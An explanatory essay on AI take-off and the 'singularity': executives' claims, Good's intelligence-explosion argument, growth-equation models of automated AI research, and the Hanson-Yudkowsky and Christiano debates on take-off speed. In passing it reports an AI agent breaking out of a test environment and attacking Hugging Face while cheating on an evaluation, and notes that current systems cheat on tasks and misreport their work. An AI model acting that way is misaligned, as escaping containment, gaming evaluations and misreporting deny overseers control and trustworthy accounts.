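# AI take-off and the idea of a new era in human history: how fast change may come, and the case for humility and caution

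## What "take-off" and "a new era" mean

An AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world sharply accelerate. The related term "singularity" popularly means the moment when AI-driven change becomes too fast for humans to understand. Both ideas go back decades, and for most of that time mainly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed them. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began applying them to the present.

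### What the company heads said

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." According to Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026), the company had debated the line beforehand, and Hassabis explained that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, could arrive in four years or sooner (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). At Stanford in June, he suggested that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

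Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now its rival, wrote "We are in the Singularity" within days. Both statements came just after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. The incident is poor evidence that the singularity has arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, who pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had set them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

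Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted. The phrase refers to scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI ability grows with computing power. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if these laws hold for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His co-founder Jack Clark is more willing to use the older word "singularity". In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund in October, printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), he said the singularity had begun.

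Altman's statements show how loosely the word "singularity" is used. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he spoke of being "in" the singularity, but in December 2026 he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). A simpler explanation than growing caution, though he may have grown more cautious between July and December, is that nobody has fixed where the singularity starts. It has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) observed in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, so these statements are close to untestable as they stand.

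### Where the ideas come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the core argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument also has an unstated step, which is that the process has to repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this step explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else.

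Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this prospect the "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and AI as one of four ways to achieve it. The others are computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Good's forecast, which has already failed, Vinge's has four years left to run.

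Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Suppose that AI ability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit inside two years, and ability would go to infinity at the two-year mark. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time, so ability keeps rising but is finite at any given date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The usual belief is that something would stop the process before then, though possibly only after an enormous rise.

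On this strict reading, Amodei's word is the more modest one. Altman's picture of the singularity is also modest, because it is an exponential curve, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. His 2025 essay describes a "long arc of exponential technological progress" that looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back.

### AI that does AI research

Good's argument depends on machines that improve machines. To build a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, researchers think of a change to the training method or the data, write the code for it, try it on a small model and check the results. They then use whatever works in a large training run on tens of thousands of specialised chips. AI doing AI research means AI systems taking over some of these steps, or eventually all of them.

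AI has been helping to improve AI for years. Ord's examples include a system that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, and another that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of such networks, in 2022. By mid-2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. The attraction is faster progress. Altman wrote that if AI lets a company do a decade's worth of research in a year, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different".

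The loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term very broadly, to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether progress explodes or the gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense recursive self-improvement has certainly begun, but we can infer very little from that about how much of the work AI does or how far progress will go. Altman called the 2025 stage a "larval version" of it.

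Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter deny even that much in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the episode. Making a smarter model takes a new training run, which people start.

The point about fixed parameters seems weaker to me than it first looks. Good asked only for a machine that can design a better machine, and a model that helps build its successor fits that description without altering itself.

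The point about who starts the run is harder to dismiss because, as Axios noted in the summer, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass" because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that there may never be a single moment that later generations pick out. He found Hassabis's word "foothills" safer.

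### Four questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement over take-off comes from conflating when it starts, how long it lasts, whether it is smooth, and where it happens.

When take-off starts depends on how it is defined. Fortune (2025) described it as the moment AI begins to improve itself, which under a loose reading happened years ago. The more traditional starting point is human-level AI, which Hassabis thinks is still to come.

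In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the duration of a take-off from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these classes with the time available for a response in mind. Governments can react over decades, and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one, but almost nobody can do anything within a few days that they had not prepared in advance.

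The meanings of these terms have since changed. A fast take-off now commonly means one that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which includes much of Bostrom's moderate class. The meaning of "slow" has shifted even more, towards shorter periods. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a "slow" view on which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. She also thinks that many people who worry little about AI agree with those who are alarmed that AGI will come soon, but expect it to transform the physical world only gradually.

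A take-off can also be continuous or discontinuous. In a continuous take-off, a slightly weaker version precedes each advance, so there are no sudden jumps. It can still be very fast, and might even finish at an earlier date than a discontinuous one, because the weaker systems help to build the stronger ones. Vinge expected a break that would surprise even the researchers who caused it, whereas Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

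### The laboratory and the economy

The last of the four questions concerns where the take-off happens. A capability take-off is a sharp acceleration in what AI systems can do, and it may be visible only inside a few companies. An economic take-off is a sharp acceleration in output, or in the technology people use. The two can be far apart. In an invented example, a company used to need a year to build each new model, and a country's hospitals might use the company's models to read scans.

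| Month | In the laboratory | In the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 starts to help build its successor | No hospital uses the model |
| 8 | Version 2 is ready | One hospital group begins a trial of version 1 |
| 13 | Version 3 is ready | The trial continues |
| 16 | Version 4 is ready | The regulator asks for more data on version 1 |
| 36 | Progress slows because chips are scarce | The first hospitals use AI daily, and doctors check every scan |
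| 72 | New versions again take a year each | Half the hospitals use AI, and the gain first shows in national statistics |

The laboratory makes three years of progress in sixteen months. An engineer there would say that a take-off had already happened, while an economist studying the national accounts would have seen no sign of it for six years. Delays this long are plausible in medicine, where a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, by Amodei's figures. But the example assumes that the AI remains subject to ordinary institutions. In the fast view that Cotra describes, AI becomes so capable that it develops centuries' worth of physical technology in months, weeks or even days, and the lag mostly disappears.

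Forecasts also differ depending on the kind of change they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which the report treats as also requiring deployment, was 2116. Neither date is very reliable now, because the first was thirteen years earlier than in a survey taken the year before, the second was forty-eight years earlier, and the wording of a question alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, the sixty-nine-year gap between them suggests that a forecast can depend heavily on the choice of milestone.

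### Views of speed and responses to them

Three views dominate the debate about how fast AI will bring change. Some people expect AI that does AI research to bring a fast take-off, with years of progress in months or less. Others expect a rapid but continuous transition, in which weaker systems give some warning of stronger ones. A third group expects diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, public bodies and daily life, to take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

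People who accept the same forecast of how fast AI will advance may still favour different policies, as Sarma and colleagues point out, because they weigh harms and benefits differently or have different options. Some would press ahead because they think the benefits are large and delay harms people too. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Altman's call in December for "common limits about how fast and how far" self-improvement may go is an example. Still others would stop the development of more capable systems until there is good reason to think that people can control them.

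## The case for a fast take-off driven by AI research

Most people who expect a fast take-off think AI research itself will cause it. Their argument is based on Good's, but it is now about a company that runs millions of copies of an AI system as researchers, and it includes an equation whose terms economists have tried to measure.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary.

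Two of the co-authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had set out much of the reasoning eighteen months earlier in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They were somewhat bolder in that paper, and thought such an explosion "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the work of AI research, unless people act to prevent it.

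### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with AI systems doing part of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues expect that part to grow quickly, and AI may well take over AI research before most other jobs. The work is almost entirely digital, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs faster. AI companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and the first company to automate its research gains a large advantage over its rivals. If the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can finish continues, then by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take a person several months, though this extrapolation is tentative. Current systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

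As AI takes over more of the research, the effective workforce grows. A company can copy a trained AI system as often as it likes, so the number of AI researchers depends on how many copies its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate this number from tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

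The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert will cost no more to run than today's systems do, but it could cost far more. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay the growth of the AI workforce only for a while, because the cost of running a system at a given level of ability falls as software improves.

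The larger workforce then has to produce better AI. Chan and colleagues support this step by arguing that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had ten times fewer researchers, or if their researchers worked ten times more slowly. This is a reasonable argument for some speed-up from more or faster researchers, but it does not show that the speed-up would be as large as the slowdown. A laboratory with enough chips for a hundred experiments a day loses a lot if its staff can design only ten, but may gain little if they can design a thousand.

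Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which can then build still better AI. If the new system is more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of it, and if it is more capable, each copy gets more done. Other technologies have similar loops that have not led to explosive progress, such as the use of computers to design better computer chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it does. While people do nine-tenths of the research, a better AI system speeds up only the remaining tenth, but once AI does all of it, every improvement in software enlarges the whole workforce. At the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

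### Why software can loop faster than hardware

AI could also help to make better chips, or more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes three separate feedback loops and gives rough odds that each would keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

The software loop is the least certain to work, but it gets the most attention because it is the quickest. A company can use a better training method, or a program that runs the same model on fewer chips, in its own research almost immediately. A better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. This delay slows the hardware loop even though hardware research has produced large gains. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for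 each doubling of cumulative research spending, though that figure may be somewhat too high.

For this reason Eth and Davidson hold compute (computing hardware and the processing done on it) fixed and ask whether software alone could produce an explosion. In reality companies would keep buying chips, which would speed up progress further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that advances in one field can speed up research in others and that economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and the six-year timeline depends on recent trends in AI continuing.

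### Acceleration or fizzle

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. The outcome then depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

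Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory whose hardware never changes. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so two AI researchers fit on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers then available need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress fizzles out.

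Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. At the dividing line, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, so every doubling of efficiency takes two months and growth is exponential.

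### The growth equation

The same reasoning has a general form, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to describe technological progress in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software. Researchers usually measure it as efficiency, so A doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

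The exponent λ accounts for crowding among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 40% faster, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

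With human researchers, L depends on how many people the companies hire. Once AI does all the research, L depends on A, since more efficient software lets the same hardware run more researchers. If C is the compute available for running them, then L = C · A. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

C stays fixed, so the growth rate can change only through A. Each improvement raises the rate of further improvement if λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent on A positive, and lowers it if λ is smaller than β.

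The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1. Under steady growth, r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Here r always means λ/β, but several papers use the letter for something else. Ord, for example, uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases but generally has a different value.

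An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on r. Suppose that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed and β is 1, so λ equals r. Efficiency initially grows threefold a year, about the rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives for recent gains in training efficiency. If r is 1.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of efficiency. After eleven months, efficiency has quadrupled and progress is twice as fast as at the start. After about 1.6 years, efficiency has risen a hundredfold and progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The table compares this with other values of r.

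| r | Time for a hundredfold gain in efficiency | Pace of progress by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.0 years | A quarter |
| 1.0 | 4.2 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 10 times |
| 1.9 | 1.0 year | 63 times |

If r stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after about 1.8 years. Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the calculation is useful only for the period before it does.

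### Estimating r from past research

Past progress gives some evidence about r even before AI takes over the research, because the same ratio applies to research by people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual method, which is to compare the growth rates of algorithm quality and research effort. If quality has grown faster, r is above 1. For instance, if efficiency triples while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

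Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers each field published every year, and measured results using earlier estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. They then worked out which values of λ and β fitted both.

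The central estimates of r ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value given the data and assumptions, was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the two other fields. The last two intervals include values well below 1, at which a take-off would fizzle.

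The data behind these figures are thin. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency, not a yearly series, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out the work of training models and ideas from neighbouring fields. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision.

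Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. By their figures, a weighted average of the two grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer from other data. They take efficiency to have tripled each year while staff and compute for experiments also roughly tripled, which gives an r of 1.

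Estimates of r from inside the companies thus fall on the dividing line, while estimates from paper counts fall above it. Part of the gap is probably because the company figures include compute as a research input and the paper counts do not. But the company figures are biased too, because they leave out academic research, which companies use freely and which has probably grown more slowly than the companies themselves. Including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

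Eth and Davidson used earlier estimates of the same kind, with central values of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. They raised these estimates to a range of roughly 1 to 4 to account for improvements that such studies leave out, including methods that make a model more useful after its main training. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because software research may be less productive when the supply of hardware stops growing. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and either one affects the result as much as the data do.

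The evidence weakly suggests that r is above 1. A modest error matters more here than in most economic estimates, because progress would fade if r were 0.9 but accelerate if it were 1.1.

### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues turn the paper-count estimates into a forecast by averaging the values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, the growth rate rises by 31% each time software quality doubles, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

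Chan and colleagues say that this result holds only if r stays constant and nothing else gets in the way. The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so extra researchers make one another more productive instead of crowding one another. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They think the data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If r stays the same but λ is 1, so that extra researchers neither help nor hinder one another, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it would take about 44 months. The explosion would still happen, but governments would have more than twice as long to respond as with a λ of 1.40.

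On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, although millions of AI researchers should raise that pace as soon as they arrive, before any feedback. Davidson and Thomas Houlden include this jump in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems that think thirty times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but by their median estimate it makes software progress only eight times as fast, mainly because the experiments still have to share the same chips.

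What happens after the jump depends on r multiplied by a discount for fixed compute. They put this product between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that returns worsen as software approaches its limits, which they place between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first systems that can automate AI research.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from ChatGPT. They have little confidence in the exact numbers, but the forecast is useful as a moderate one among people who take the software loop seriously. Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible, while Davidson and Houlden think that even thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

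### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

**AI must do all of the research** for the step L = C · A to hold. If one-twentieth of the work still needs a person and takes as long as it does now, progress can be at most twenty times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

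This assumption also explains why an r above 1 would not mean that an explosion has already begun. In Cunningham and colleagues' equation, r is multiplied by two other factors, which measure how much a gain in efficiency raises AI's capabilities and how much a gain in capabilities raises total research effort. Under full automation, with L = C · A, these two factors multiply to 1 and drop out. At present, people and experiments account for much of the research effort, so their product is less than 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

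**Research labour must be able to drive progress without more compute.** This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because if it is wrong, progress could slow down instead of accelerating. All the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that help much more at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. When Ho and Whitfill make a simple adjustment for fixed compute, all their estimates of r fall below 1. However, more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI systems doing research might learn more from small experiments than people do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

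**The argument assumes that more researchers are a fair substitute for better ones.** The equation describes AI systems becoming cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the systems need not become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would hardly change the world. To apply the equation to smarter systems, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in intelligence would contribute more than the equation implies. Ord regards the equation as a kind of lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was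 more useful.

**The argument assumes that the equation holds at speeds nobody has observed.** Economists have tested it on economies where research grows by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply research labour many times over within a year or two. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries have to come before others, and each round of the loop takes time.

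**The limits of software must lie well above human level.** Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 before AI has taken over the research. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a limit just above the first AI systems that can do this research. Human abilities vary widely, which suggests that evolution did not stop at a ceiling. The first such systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be room for more efficient learning. This argument seems sound, but it supports only the claim that better software is possible and gives little indication of how hard it would be to find.

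Even a fizzle could begin quickly. If r is 0.7 and AI researchers have cut the doubling time of software to one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, then slow down substantially. They consider this very roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems that can already do the work of AI researchers.

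## The case for a rapid but continuous transition

Under the growth equation, progress can become very fast without jumping, because each improvement raises the rate of the next by only a little. Many people who expect AI to transform the world within years think the transition will happen this way, with weaker systems already in wide use before the most powerful ones arrive. They disagree with those who expect a sudden leap mostly about what the world will look like just before that point.

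### One system or many firms

The dispute took shape in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether AI would "FOOM", meaning take off suddenly. They debated the question again live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes both rounds.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the right design for a general intelligence, which would then improve itself until nobody else could compete with it. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills and tools, which many firms would improve piece by piece. Firms buy from and copy one another, so an advance in one place soon helps the rest, and the whole economy speeds up.

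Events since then have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalled Hanson's model as implying that deep learning could not work, because every skill would need its own engineering. One general training method now produces models that can write, program and do mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But several companies have built such models at about the same time, and none is far ahead of the others, which fits Hanson's view better.

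### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden leap comes from evolution. Fairly few genetic changes separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear power stations. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. If a small design change once had such a large effect, AI researchers could stumble on a similar change.

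Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for traits that have little to do with science or technology, so it would be unsurprising, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, if simple changes made them much better at either. AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak.

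*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence about the future of AI, adds that humans may owe more of their success to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that because each animal learns from scratch and its learning dies with it, progress was bound to speed up sharply once culture let one generation build on the last. It sees no reason to expect a similar sudden gain in AI, because developers do not train AI in this wasteful way.

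Yudkowsky replied that the existence of humans proves that some design can succeed in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but it shows only that a leap is possible. Events since then have supported Christiano on this point, because companies found a huge market for general systems that fell well short of human ability. According to Altman, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day by June 2025. Yudkowsky had also allowed for this, saying that shallower systems might "hang around for a few years" before deeper ones arrived.

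### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the more intelligent one would. In support, he argued that if investors would pay a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth paying half as much for one that could only transform it, since the owner would enjoy six months of "absurd profits".

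Christiano called this a "slow" take-off, which is misleading because on this view AI changes the world earlier, relative to the date of superintelligence, than on the fast view. According to a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky accepted the first step but rejected the second. He argued that a precursor with nearly all of a technology's ideas may have almost none of its effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an almost critical pile existed an hour before the first critical nuclear reactor, but a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement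 will come before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

Like the reactor, a feedback loop dies out below a threshold and accelerates above it. The comparison is less helpful on timing, because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, while a new AI model takes months to build. AI could therefore cross the threshold without anything dramatic happening that week.

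### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a test for distinguishing a slow take-off from a fast one. In a slow take-off, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow take-off therefore includes four years in which the economy grows, on average, about six times as fast as it does now, which everyone would notice.

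In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He expected earlier systems to add little to output because regulation and bureaucracy, rather than technology, limit how fast most of the economy can change.

Past economic growth mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examines estimates of world output to see whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. It finds only two apparent exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC and the other between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern. However, the earlier exception coincides with the beginning of farming, one of the two changes people most often compare to transformative AI, and the data for that period are sparse.

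The test also has a flaw, because its result depends on how fast AI grows as well as how smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may have little effect on total output until it is almost large enough to dominate the economy. Suppose, for illustration, that AI starts at about 1% of output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The table shows how fast total output grows if AI's share of the starting output triples every year, and if it quadruples.

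| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI part triples | 5% | 9% | 18% | 42% | 85% | 136% |
| AI part quadruples | 6% | 14% | 42% | 113% | 209% | 270% |

AI grows smoothly in both cases. If it triples, output more than triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which passes the test. If it quadruples, output rises by only 78% in the four years before that doubling, which fails the test. Failing the test would therefore be poor evidence that AI itself had jumped.

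Christiano's test is also hard to reconcile with short forecasts. Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive within four years. If it does, and output first doubles in a single year soon afterwards, the four-year doubling would have to start about now for the transition to pass the test. That would require growth of about 19% a year, and world output is growing far more slowly. So if AGI arrives that soon, either the one-year doubling will come well after it, or the transition will fail the test.

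### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined how often technologies jump. Researchers looked for inventions that seemed to have caused a leap, found historical data on something each invention improved, and extended the earlier trend. They measured each leap in years of progress at the old rate. If a machine's output had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

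Across 38 trends, they found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, from 63 events. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust. These included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, which were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The two AI trends were smooth. Chess programs made no ten-year leap between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made none with AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, although the earlier data covered only two years.

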